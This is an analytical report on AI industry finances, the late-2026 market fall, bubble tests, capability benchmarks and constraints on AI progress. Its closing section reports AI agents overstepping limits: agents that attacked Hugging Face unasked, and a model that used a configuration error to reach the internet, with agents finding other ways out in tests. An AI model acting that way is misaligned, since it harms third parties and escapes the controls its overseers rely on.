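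Anthropic's commitments are a bigger worry than its losses. It has promised to pay $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments because the contracts fix no amount. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent by value of seven contracts worth $630 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Most of its revenue, by contrast, comes from customers who pay for what they use and could use less next month.

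OpenAI's position is harder to establish. On 1 December The Information, citing people familiar with the company's finances, reported that OpenAI would burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. It also reported a revenue forecast of $105 billion for 2027, three times the 2026 figure, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). That implies revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, less than the cash OpenAI would burn that year. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters. The Stargate plan's $500 billion was a joint target for several companies, not an amount OpenAI must pay alone.

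Estimates of OpenAI's revenue also vary with the method. A run rate scales recent revenue up to a full year, and a company can choose which weeks or products to count. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI reported a run rate of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. Four times its third-quarter revenue is about $40 billion. Fast growth could explain part of the gap between $40 billion and $50 billion, since the latest month's revenue would be above the quarter's average, but it cannot explain why the reported run rate fell by $20 billion in a month.

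### Why lab revenue and cloud revenue do not add up

Adding these revenues to those of the cloud companies and comparing the total with the $290 billion would count some of the money twice. In the first nine months of 2026 Anthropic spent 57 percent of its revenue on compute and infrastructure, according to HeadTopics' *アンソロピック11月19日にIPO 公開価格1株70〜78ドル、最大644億ドル調達へ* (2026). If a law firm pays Anthropic $100 to use Claude, about $57 of that would therefore go to companies such as Amazon and Google. Anthropic and those companies would together report about $157 of revenue, although the law firm spent only $100.

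Reselling makes the overlap worse. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power and also sell Claude to their own customers (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic, so some of what Anthropic pays them may be money they invested in it. Microsoft also has $677 billion of commercial contracts that it has yet to fulfil, and any part of that promised by a lab depends on the lab's ability to pay.

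It is better to count revenue at one point in the chain. At the customers' end, Anthropic and OpenAI together earned revenue at a rate of about $108 billion a year in the third quarter. This figure leaves out Google's and Microsoft's own AI products, spending by companies that rent chips to run their own models, and whatever AI adds to Meta's advertising revenue. It also overstates what reaches the cloud companies, because the labs spend part of it on staff and other costs.

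AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud had combined revenue of about $110 billion in the third quarter, roughly $39 billion more than a year earlier. Over a full year, that increase would be worth nearly $160 billion. Some of the increase was unrelated to AI, and some of Google's came from selling chips outright. But much of the equipment the companies bought in 2026 was not yet producing revenue, so the growth came largely from earlier, smaller spending.

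Both counts fall well short of $290 billion, as expected at this stage. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year, and Azure's grew by 48 percent. If growth like that lasted through 2027, revenue could plausibly cover 2026's spending, but covering a trillion dollars more at the same time would be much harder. How long customers keep increasing their spending depends on what they gain from AI, which company accounts do not measure.

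### Can one generation of models pay for the next?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for treating each model as a separate company. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion training a model, which earns $2 billion the next year after running costs. In that second year the lab also spends $4 billion training a successor, so its accounts show a $2 billion loss. In the third year the successor earns $8 billion, but the lab spends $16 billion on another model and the loss grows to $8 billion. Both models earn twice what they cost to train, and the lab could make a large profit by not training the next one.

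Anthropic's results in the first half of 2026 support this view. In the last quarter of 2025, the company earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute. By the second quarter of 2026 it was earning $2.08, and it ended the half-year with $3.45 billion of free cash flow. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable and notes that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. However, the cash flow came while Anthropic rented nearly all its computing power and spent only $482 million on capital expenditure. Tully reports that it is starting to buy its own chips.

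In the third quarter, Anthropic's compute costs rose to about $9.9 billion from $5.6 billion, and its revenue per dollar of compute fell back to about $1.72. Its adjusted margin was still 11 percent, but such measures leave out what a company pays its staff in shares, which is a cost to the other shareholders.

Sceptics accept that a lab can sell its current model at a profit but deny that this profit covers the cost of the next one. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably earned more than it cost to run, but did not earn enough during its few months as the company's leading model to repay its research and development. In the example above, the first model needed a full year to earn its $2 billion. If a rival had released a better model after four months, the first model would have earned about $700 million and lost money.

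OpenAI's forecasts also fit the sceptics' view. If the reported figures are right, it expects its revenue to rise by about $70 billion between 2026 and 2027 but its cash burn to fall by only $5 billion, so its spending would rise by roughly $65 billion. The forecasts fit Amodei's account of a healthy company investing in its future equally well, because in both accounts the losses continue for as long as the lab keeps training larger models.

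The disagreement is about whether a lab could cut its training budget and keep its customers. If it could, training is an optional investment, and the profit on existing models is the better guide to what the business is worth. If customers would leave for a better model within months, the lab has to keep training to sell anything, and it is more accurate to count training as a running cost.

The evidence so far favours the sceptics on this point. thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to a period when its models lost ground to competitors', and reads the S-1 as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI does more of the work of improving AI. Prices are also under pressure. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) notes that in October OpenAI launched a model for routine office work at half the price of two others in its range.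 An industry-wide slowdown would be different, because no lab would have to worry about rivals pulling ahead. Training costs could then fall while revenue held up, at least until cheaper copies of the best models caught up.

To pay the $70.7 billion due by September 2027 and keep compute at 57 percent of revenue, Anthropic needs about $124 billion of revenue in those twelve months, nearly twice its third-quarter rate. Growth of about 25 percent a quarter would be enough, well below the 46 percent it achieved in the third quarter. The estimate is crude because some of the payments may be for equipment that lasts several years. Anthropic also has enough cash to miss the target for a year or two. OpenAI had a smaller business and far larger losses, so it has much less room for a disappointing year.

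## Is the AI boom a financial bubble, and did it burst in November 2026?

OpenAI loses money and depends on outside financing, and several of its financiers also sell it chips or computing power. These overlapping deals, and the debt behind them, are a large part of the case that the boom is a bubble. That case gained some support in the autumn of 2026, when chip makers' shares fell about 45 percent from their peak and shares of some heavily indebted companies fell 70 percent. Those falls are a bust by any ordinary standard, but the S&P 500 fell only a little over 11 percent and had recovered about half of that by 1 December.

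### How the money circulates

In circular financing, a supplier funds its own customers. Suppose Nvidia invests $1 billion in a neocloud, a newer company that buys AI chips, usually with borrowed money, and rents them out. Nvidia's backing reassures lenders, so the neocloud borrows another $3 billion and spends most of the total on Nvidia's chips. It rents the chips to an AI lab, which pays with money from its own investors, who may include Nvidia. Nvidia now has billions of dollars in sales and shares in one or both companies, although the lab may not yet have earned much from its users.

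CoreWeave is the best-known neocloud. Nvidia owns part of it, sells it chips, and has agreed to buy, until April 2032, computing capacity that CoreWeave can't rent to others. Világgazdaság's *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (2026) puts the value of that agreement at $6.3 billion or more, while Boursorama's *L'IA se finance à 55% en circuit fermé* puts it at $6.3 billion or less, so it is unclear how far the agreement protects CoreWeave's lenders.

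The largest such arrangement involves a data centre site in Ohio. Lee (2026), in *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가*, follows the money, partly from Nvidia's report to the American market regulator:

1. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, sold bonds in September 2026. On 1 October it used the proceeds to pay OpenAI a final $10 billion.
2. OpenAI spends its investors' money on data centre rent and chips.
3. The rent goes to an energy company in SoftBank's own group. The chip money goes to Nvidia, the only chip supplier for the Ohio site.
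4. Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI, and in August it guaranteed up to $105 billion of an OpenAI affiliate's payments for the site's land, power and buildings.

If the affiliate stops paying, Nvidia has to pay instead. The guarantee is smaller than Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter, so Nvidia could probably afford it. But OpenAI would be most likely to miss payments when demand for AI was weak, and Nvidia's chip sales would probably be falling at the same time.

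Lee also found that the value of Nvidia's stakes in other companies rose from $35.1 billion in late January to $93.9 billion in late July. Some of the increase came from new investment and some from higher share prices, particularly among listed companies, where Nvidia's holdings more than tripled to $42.8 billion.

Cloud companies make similar deals. In February 2026 Amazon announced it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, most of it conditional, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $100 billion of Amazon's cloud services over eight years. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia together promised to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. In both cases the suppliers' money would cover at most half of the purchases, so the labs would have to get the rest from customers or other investors.

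Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, studied 1,246 AI companies to measure how common these ties are. They found that other AI companies provided 55.2 percent of the funding, by value, that these companies received between 2021 and 2025. When one AI company funded another, the two also did business together in 16.1 percent of deals, but those deals made up 46.4 percent of the value. In most of the circular relationships, the investor was funding a customer. Among American companies generally, according to Boursorama, one company owns a stake in the other in only 3.3 percent of supplier-customer relationships.

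The BIS figures overstate circular financing because they count an entire funding round even if an AI company supplied a small part of it. If Nvidia put $1 billion into a $10 billion round and pension funds supplied the rest, all $10 billion would count. On the other hand, the figures stop in 2025 and leave out the Ohio guarantee.

A supplier can have good reasons to fund its customers. A chip maker can see how fast a customer is using its products, so it can judge the risk better than a bank, and the customer gets access to scarce chips. But if the customer fails, the supplier loses both its sales and its investment. Before the telecoms bubble burst, the equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent operators the money to buy their products. Nvidia mostly holds shares, which a struggling customer doesn't have to repay, so its stakes are less likely than loans to push that customer into default.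 The Ohio guarantee is closer to Lucent's and Nortel's lending.

### Who is borrowing, and on what terms

The hyperscalers were already borrowing heavily before their capital spending exceeded their cash in 2026. Their bond sales passed $100 billion in 2025 (BIS, *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, 2026). Morgan Stanley expects borrowers worldwide to issue nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total (Minevich, *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, 2026).

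Lenders treat strong and weak borrowers very differently. In October the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 passed 16 percent, a level that usually means investors fear the company won't repay. Minevich cites an estimate that CoreWeave has a nearly 63 percent chance of defaulting within five years. Such estimates normally come from market prices, which include a reward for taking risk, so the true chance is probably lower. CoreWeave said in November that it would not sell ordinary bonds at such prices and would instead borrow against its customers' contracts. At the end of the month its banks began selling a loan backed by a contract with Meta. Lenders would rely on Meta rather than CoreWeave to pay, and the banks expected the loan to get a much better credit rating than CoreWeave's own debt.

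Outsiders find it hard to tell who would bear the losses. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the BIS's annual report described the terms of many AI deals as "typically poorly disclosed" and warned that borrowers might pledge the same asset more than once. *New Analysis Finds Signs the AI Bubble Is About to Blow* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the Open Markets Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the market to subprime mortgages because financiers are repackaging data centre debt and selling it to pension funds. That comparison looks premature. The Standard's *BIS says global market AI momentum showing signs of vulnerability* reports that in September Frank Smets, the BIS's head of economic analysis, was worried by how opaque the deals were but saw "no signs of stress" in markets overall. The trouble in October was concentrated among the weaker borrowers.

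### The fall, from October to early December

Chip shares started falling well before November. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was already about 24 percent below its June high on 19 October, according to CEIBS's *AI Bubble*. So neither the midterm elections nor the crisis at Nvidia can have started the decline.

**Doubts about spending.** In mid-October a chart of CoreWeave's bond yields went viral. CoreWeave's shares and bonds fell sharply, and AI shares fell around the world, according to Investing News Network (2026). Big cloud companies' revenue was still growing quickly, but investors were asking whether companies could afford to keep building. The worry eased when CoreWeave reported its results in November, enough for a short rally on the 11th.

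Share prices rose at first on the midterm election result, then fell on 5 November as investors considered the votes against data centres. Martin reported that the Nasdaq Composite lost 5 percent, CoreWeave 10 percent, and the memory-chip makers Micron 17 percent and Sandisk 22 percent. Diversified technology companies did better, particularly those that had already secured data centre capacity. This pattern is consistent with investors fearing limits on construction, which would hurt companies that sell equipment for new data centres and protect those that already have capacity.

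**Nvidia's leadership.** Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November after reports that he had an affair with a businesswoman whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspected of working for China. Huang later said he did not believe she was a spy or that he had given her confidential information. By then Nvidia's shares had fallen as much as 19 percent in less than a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia shares tumble after Jensen Huang resigns as CEO*. Neoclouds' shares fell too. The news had nothing to do with what AI can earn, but Nvidia was the world's most valuable company and its backing helps neoclouds borrow. Its shares jumped when the board reinstated Huang on 23 November.

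Higher interest rates weighed on the market throughout. The Federal Reserve had raised its rate in 2026 for the first time since 2023, and on 25 November its preferred measure of inflation was 3.8 percent, against a target of 2 percent. Rising rates reduce the value of distant profits the most. If investors require 4 percent a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $68 today, but at 5 percent it is worth about $61. Companies that depend on borrowing also have to pay more for it.

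Interest rates can't explain the rebound, though, because AI shares rose on 1 December despite high bond yields and an expected rate rise. The yield on ten-year American government bonds closed that day at 5.053 percent, its highest since 18 November, according to Newsit's *Wall Street* (2026). Traders put the chance of another rate rise at the Fed's meeting on 8 and 9 December at nearly 90 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

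The causes overlapped too much for anyone to say what percentage of the fall each one caused. Interest rates and doubts about spending best explain why the companies with the most debt fell furthest, while the votes and Huang's resignation explain particular bad days.

| Shares | Peak | Fall from the peak |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | Early October 2026 | More than 11 percent at the low; 5.3 percent on 1 December |
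| Nasdaq-100 | Early October 2026 | More than 20 percent at the low; about 12 percent on 1 December |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | June 2026 | About 45 percent in late November |
| Nvidia | 6 October 2026 | Nearly half at the low; about 34 percent on 1 December |
| CoreWeave | May 2026 | 70 percent by 5 November |
| Oracle | Autumn 2025 | About 70 percent in late November |

News organisations have given different figures for the same fall, mostly because they measured it differently. Investing News Network reported that the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, briefly entered a bear market. McGeever (2026), in *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?*, wrote that the Nasdaq had not truly done so, because he counts a bear market only when an index closes at least 20 percent below its highest close. On 25 November the Nasdaq-100 fell below 25,000 points,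 more than 20 percent under its record of about 31,361, but it closed near 26,047, about 17 percent under the record, according to *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (The Business Times, 2026).

The reported falls in Nvidia's shares also differ partly because they refer to different times. HeadTopics' *US Stocks Rise as Nvidia and AI Shares Extend Recovery* reported that the shares had nearly halved at their worst point. McGeever's "nearly 40 percent" was the fall before the shares rose on 1 December, and 34 percent was the fall after. McGeever was still rounding up, because Nvidia rose only 2.8 percent that day and must have started it about 36 percent down.

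The rebound was fast, but by early December it was only about a week old. The S&P 500 had its best week since April 2025 at the end of November. On 2 December the recovery in technology shares faded after critical reactions to Huang's hearing in Congress, and the index closed almost unchanged at 7,401.26, according to trend's *US-Börsen schließen uneinheitlich* (2026).

### Anthropic sells shares in a falling market

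Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the planned range, and they opened at $111.50 on 19 November. The next day the Nasdaq had its worst day of the sell-off. The shares briefly fell below $83 the following week and closed at $110.76 on 1 December, according to The Business Times. That is 33 percent above the offer price. Investing News Network reported a gain of about 14 percent, which fits if it measured from the first day's close, since The Irish Times put the first-day rise at 17 percent.

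Investors bought a record share offering in the same week that the S&P 500 fell 10 percent below its peak. This is good evidence that they had not given up on AI and that the strongest labs could still raise money. But demand for a new listing can fade quickly. Shares in SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI lab xAI, soared when it listed in June and were down about 35 percent a month later.

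Anthropic's share price also depends on a lot of future growth. DonanımHaber's *170 yıllık finans tarihi incelendi* says Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing, which is about 22 times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. If the shares one day traded at 17 times earnings, as the S&P 500 did on 1 December, Anthropic would have to earn about $88 billion a year to be worth the same amount. At a 25% profit margin, that would take about $350 billion of yearly revenue, five times the third-quarter rate. This is possible, since Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September, but an investor who bought at $1.5 trillion would have made nothing by then.

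### Tests for a bubble

Economists have tried to define bubbles in ways that can be checked. A group at Harvard studied American industries whose share prices had risen far more than the market over two years, and counted a crash as a fall of at least 40 percent within the next two. Industries that had beaten the market by 50 percent crashed 19 percent of the time, and those that had beaten it by 100 percent crashed 54 percent of the time. Of the 15 industries that had risen 150 percent or more, 12 crashed.

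Chip shares meet the 40 percent threshold, but the Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 do not. The Nasdaq-100 rose about 90 percent from its April 2025 low to its October 2026 record, but the test counts only the gain in excess of the whole market's, which was smaller. So the test did not give a strong warning about technology shares in general. It also rests on only fifteen cases, and the Harvard group found that average returns after a steep rise were not unusually low, because industries that did not crash often kept rising. Someone who sold after every steep rise would have avoided most crashes but missed many large gains.

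Marco Grotteria, Afonso Alves Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis, of London Business School and the University of Cambridge, used newspaper warnings instead of prices. They had language models read 795,964 articles from The Economist going back to 1843 and look for five signs:

- stories that encourage speculation
- warnings from regulators
- excessive risk-taking
- worries about high valuations
- reports of euphoria

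The researchers combined the signs into a monthly index and checked it against 22 past bubbles in ten countries. Their preferred method gave a 97 percent probability that the American market was in a bubble in September 2026, while two other methods gave about 40 percent.

The 97 percent is the chance that the market is in a bubble, not the chance of a crash, and the researchers stress that warning signs can come months or years before prices peak. The gap between 97 and 40 percent shows how much the answer depends on the method. Their index was higher in a random bubble month than in a random ordinary month 74 percent of the time, when chance alone would give 50 percent. According to Portfolio's *Közel a piaci összeomlás egy friss tanulmány szerint, évekig tarthat a hatása* (2026), the researchers also admit that the language models already had information about past crashes. A model with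 information about the 1929 crash may rate an article from 1928 as more alarming than a reader at the time would have.

Their work is most useful for judging how much weight to give warnings. On average, the articles implied a 20 percent chance of a severe crash within six months, but such a crash followed only 5.7 percent of the time. Unusually intense warnings did tend to be followed by weak Nasdaq returns over the next one to two years, although McGeever suspects the long slump after 2000 accounts for some of this.

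Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood give another reason for caution about timing. They studied American shares that had doubled within six months and later lost at least half their value. According to klementoninvesting, in *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon*, about a quarter took more than a year after their peak to fall that far. Press talk of a bubble in Yahoo peaked about a year before its share price and had roughly halved by the time the shares crashed. The study covers only shares that crashed, so it can't show how often booms end without a crash.

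Yardeni Research, an investment research firm, scores bubble conditions separately from triggers that might end a bubble, such as credit growth and rising bond yields. In October its experimental meter, built with Anthropic's Claude, gave bubble conditions 83 out of 100 and triggers only 34, according to Asianet Newsable's *Yardeni’s Meter Sees AI Bubble, But No Burst Yet*. The S&P 500 entered a bear market within two years after 9 percent of the 54 past quarters with similar readings, compared with 42 percent when both readings were high. Many of those 54 quarters come from the same few booms, so the 9 percent rests on fewer than 54 separate cases. It would also be out of date if rates kept rising.

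All these tests measure market conditions or sentiment, but a bubble can also be in spending. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models companies competing for a few dominant positions. Each company counts the business it takes from a rival as a gain, although society gains nothing from the transfer, so together they build too much. The model puts AI investment at about 1.5 times the level that would benefit society most. This estimate assumes that a few winners will take most of the market. If several labs keep competing on price, winning is worth less and companies have less reason to race, though they may have spent the money before they find that out.

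### Earnings rose while prices fell

The best argument that the boom was not a bubble, at least for the market as a whole, is that earnings kept up with prices. By 1 December, the S&P 500 had dropped to about 17 times expected earnings. McGeever's figure is higher, at 19.5 times, only because he uses the past twelve months' earnings, and the two figures are consistent if analysts expect earnings to grow by about 15 percent in the next year. By his measure, shares were cheaper than their five-year and ten-year averages and about level with their 30-year average, which is unusual in a bubble.

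Sceptics reply that AI spending inflates the earnings. They have a point, because chip makers and their customers record the same purchase over different periods. Suppose a chip maker sells a cloud company $100 of chips that cost $30 to make. The chip maker books a $70 profit at once, while the cloud company spreads its $100 cost over five years, at $20 a year. If both companies are in the S&P 500, their combined profit rises by $50 in the first year, even if nobody rents the chips. The table shows their combined profit in dollars, excluding rental income, for three patterns of buying.

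| Year | Buys chips once | Buys $100 of chips every year | Buys 40 percent more every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +50 | +50 | +50 |
| 2 | −20 | +30 | +50 |
| 3 | −20 | +10 | +50 |
| 4 | −20 | −10 | +50 |
| 5 | −20 | −30 | +50 |

The effect raises profits only while spending grows quickly. On these assumptions, it turns negative if growth stays below about 22 percent a year, and from then on the cloud company needs enough rent to cover the difference. If the effect made up 10 percent of the S&P 500's earnings, excluding it would put the index at nearly 22 times the past year's earnings, which is expensive but not extreme.

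Cash flow is harder to inflate than profit, because it includes the full cost of chips when a company pays for them. The largest cloud companies went from a cash surplus in 2025 to a deficit in 2026, but most of that change did not show up in their reported profits.

Circular financing could also inflate earnings, but probably by less. Nvidia's stakes grew by about $59 billion in six months. Even if all of that had been new cash that came back to buy Nvidia's chips, most of Nvidia's revenue would still have come from elsewhere. The labs also have real customers, and in the third quarter Anthropic had more than it could serve cheaply.

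Expected earnings are the weaker part of the defence. Much of what analysts expect chip makers to earn in 2027 is money that the hyperscalers plan to spend, so the S&P 500 looks cheap at 17 times expected earnings only if those plans go ahead. If their spending grew 37 percent, from about $730 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2027, it would keep lifting reported profits on the assumptions in the table. Earnings would start to suffer once spending levelled off, even without a cut.

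## Is AI progress slowing, and what could stop it?

Companies will keep raising their spending on chips only while they expect it to produce better models. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a general slowdown. The broadest public index of AI capability had risen steadily for two years and then jumped in November, and outside researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Two other well-known measures had become hard to interpret because their tests were too easy for the best models.

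### The main measures

A test, or benchmark, stops being useful once the best models get almost everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch started in 2025 with more than three dozen benchmarks and scored a model only if it had results on at least four. Globaia, which publishes charts of AI trends, now counts more than fifty. Suppose two models took an easy test, and only the stronger one also took a hard test. Their results on the easy test show how far apart they are, and the stronger model's result on the hard test helps show how much harder that test is. With enough overlaps, Epoch can compare models that have no test in common.

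Epoch AI found that the best score on its scale for AI models had risen by a steady 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Models without reasoning training gained only 6 points a year. Epoch arbitrarily set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. GPT-4 scored 122 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026.

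Starting the line from the 136.6 that OpenAI's o1-mini scored in September 2024 would put it at about 167 in November 2026. Fable 5.2 is 7 points above that, or half a year ahead. One model is weak evidence of a faster trend, especially because Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds new models. The acceleration of 2024 is much better established. Epoch calculates that the index began rising 90 percent faster in April of that year, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

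METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it has a 50 percent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long an expert needs for each task, has the model attempt them, and fits a curve to its chance of success as tasks get longer. The time horizon of frontier models rose from two seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, and since 2023 it has doubled every 129 days.

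METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable, because the crossing point then depends mostly on the shape of the curve. In simplified form, the curve is:

**Odds of success = (h / t)^b**

Here t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and b is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose a model completes 80 percent of four-hour tasks, which is odds of 4 to 1. If b is 1, its horizon is 16 hours. If b is 2, the horizon is 8 hours, and if b is 0.7, it is 29 hours. Only results on much longer tasks could show which value of b is right, and METR has few such results. METR (2026) had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and its estimate of b was very sensitive to how models did on the easiest tasks. METR has also acknowledged that its newest set contains relatively few tasks that the latest models fail.

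METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, but Understanding AI points out that the range was 5 to 66 hours. METR's time horizons are good evidence of rapid growth up to early 2026, but almost no evidence about the months since. They also mainly cover software and research tasks. When METR (2026) applied the method to tasks that involve viewing a screen and using a computer, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

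The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch, can no longer measure much further progress either. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Globaia's chart for November shows a best FrontierMath score of only 52 percent, probably because it uses a different set of the problems. The scores on the hardest tier are strong evidence of progress up to September, but even a model twice as good as Astra could hardly score higher.

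### Electricity, chips and data

According to Globaia's figures, the computing power used to train the largest models has grown more than 10,000-fold since 2020, or roughly fourfold a year. Several things could stop that growth, and progress would probably slow if they did.

Electricity is the simplest case. Suppose training compute quadruples each year while new chips do 40 percent more computing per watt. The power needed would then nearly triple each year, so a run that draws 1 gigawatt today would be followed three years later by one that draws about 23 gigawatts, most of Britain's average demand. Labs can spread a run over several sites, but each site needs a grid connection, and the November votes against data centres will make some connections harder to get.

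An AI chip needs fast memory mounted beside it, and only a few companies can make leading-edge versions of either part. A new factory takes years to build, so supply responds slowly to a rush of orders. In June 2026 Anthropic's researchers suggested that chip fabrication, grid expansion and the links that carry data between chips might limit progress more than any shortage of intelligence, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* (2026). Chip rental prices were mixed in late 2026, so they don't show clearly whether chips are still scarce.

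Training data is limited because people write new text slowly. By a common rule of thumb, a model trained with four times the compute needs about twice as much text, so at recent rates of compute growth a lab would have to double its supply every year. Labs can work around this limit by having models write training material for their successors, an approach that Globaia describes as being at an early stage. They can also train models on problems instead of text.

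That second method is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to success. RL played a large part in producing the reasoning models behind the acceleration of 2024, but it needs more computation for each check as tasks get longer. A model may write nearly 50 times as much on an eight-hour task as on a ten-minute one, yet its work is still checked only once, at the end.

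Labs could raise spending on RL quickly while it was a small part of their training budgets. If RL takes 5 percent of a budget, a tenfold increase adds 45 percent to the total. If it already takes half, a tenfold increase makes the total five and a half times as large. Once RL takes up most of the budget, spending on it can grow only about as fast as the budget itself. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has made a similar argument and expects progress to slow from 2027. The arithmetic is sound, but the timing depends on how much of their budgets labs already spend on RL, which they seldom publish.

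AI development had not clearly reached any of these limits by late 2026. In 2024 Epoch's researchers judged that training compute could probably keep growing at its recent pace until 2030, with electricity and chips the tightest constraints. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and saw no evidence of a serious obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its view several times during the work. The conclusion also concerns one of the richest labs, and a poorer one could run short much sooner.

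### Money, and what a halving would do

Money may run short before electricity does. If the largest cloud companies' capital spending grows 37 percent in 2027, to $1 trillion, and each dollar buys 40 percent more computing than a year earlier, they would install about 1.9 times as much new capacity as in 2026. That is less than half the recent growth in training compute. Labs could keep their training runs growing faster by using a bigger share of their chips or running them for longer, but neither can go on for many years.

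Optimists reply that AI companies will earn the money themselves. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Growth has since slowed. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue grew 46 to 50 percent in the third quarter, which is between four- and fivefold over a year and still enough to pay for a lot of compute if it lasts.

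*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers a way to estimate what happens if it doesn't. The paper's formula assumes that time horizons grow in proportion to compute:

**Future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth**

Growth here means the number of doublings a year. Fourfold growth is two doublings, so halving the number of doublings leaves twofold growth, close to the 1.9-fold that the cloud companies' plans implied. A model with a 16-hour horizon, the longest that METR trusts, would need a horizon ten times as long to reach a milestone of 160 hours, about a month of one person's work.

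1. The horizon has to grow tenfold, which takes about 3.3 doublings.
2. At 129 days each, those take about 14 months.
3. If compute growth halves, each doubling takes 258 days, and the milestone arrives after about 28 months.
4. The delay is therefore about 14 months.

For a milestone of 1,600 hours, most of a working year, the delay would be 28 months. The paper, which uses OpenAI's own forecasts of its spending, also projects longer delays for longer horizons and for milestones that require a model to succeed more reliably. A fall in funding would therefore have little effect on the models released in the few months afterward, but a large effect on the ones investors are counting on for the end of the decade.

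Progress may not slow in proportion to compute growth. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up in 2026, so progress can accelerate for other reasons, and those could soften the effect of a funding cut. But they depend on compute too. If AI systems are doing more of the research, a lab with fewer chips can run fewer of them and test fewer of their ideas.

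### Slowing down on purpose

Labs can also slow down by choice. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, gives two reasons for doing so. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a wider agreement with countries such as China. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

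By then both labs had already paused some training. OpenAI stopped part of its work after the Hugging Face attack, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI stopped again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company said its agents then found other ways out in tests, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training restarted on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

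| Lab and month | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | RL training of models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Its riskier RL training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | RL training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | The start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

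Pauses this short have little effect on the trend. If a pause pushed everything back by its own length, an 11-day pause would make time horizons on any given date about 6 percent shorter than they would otherwise be, and a six-week pause would make them about 20 percent shorter. Anthropic used its delay to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 issues in its systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It also stopped general release of new frontier models.

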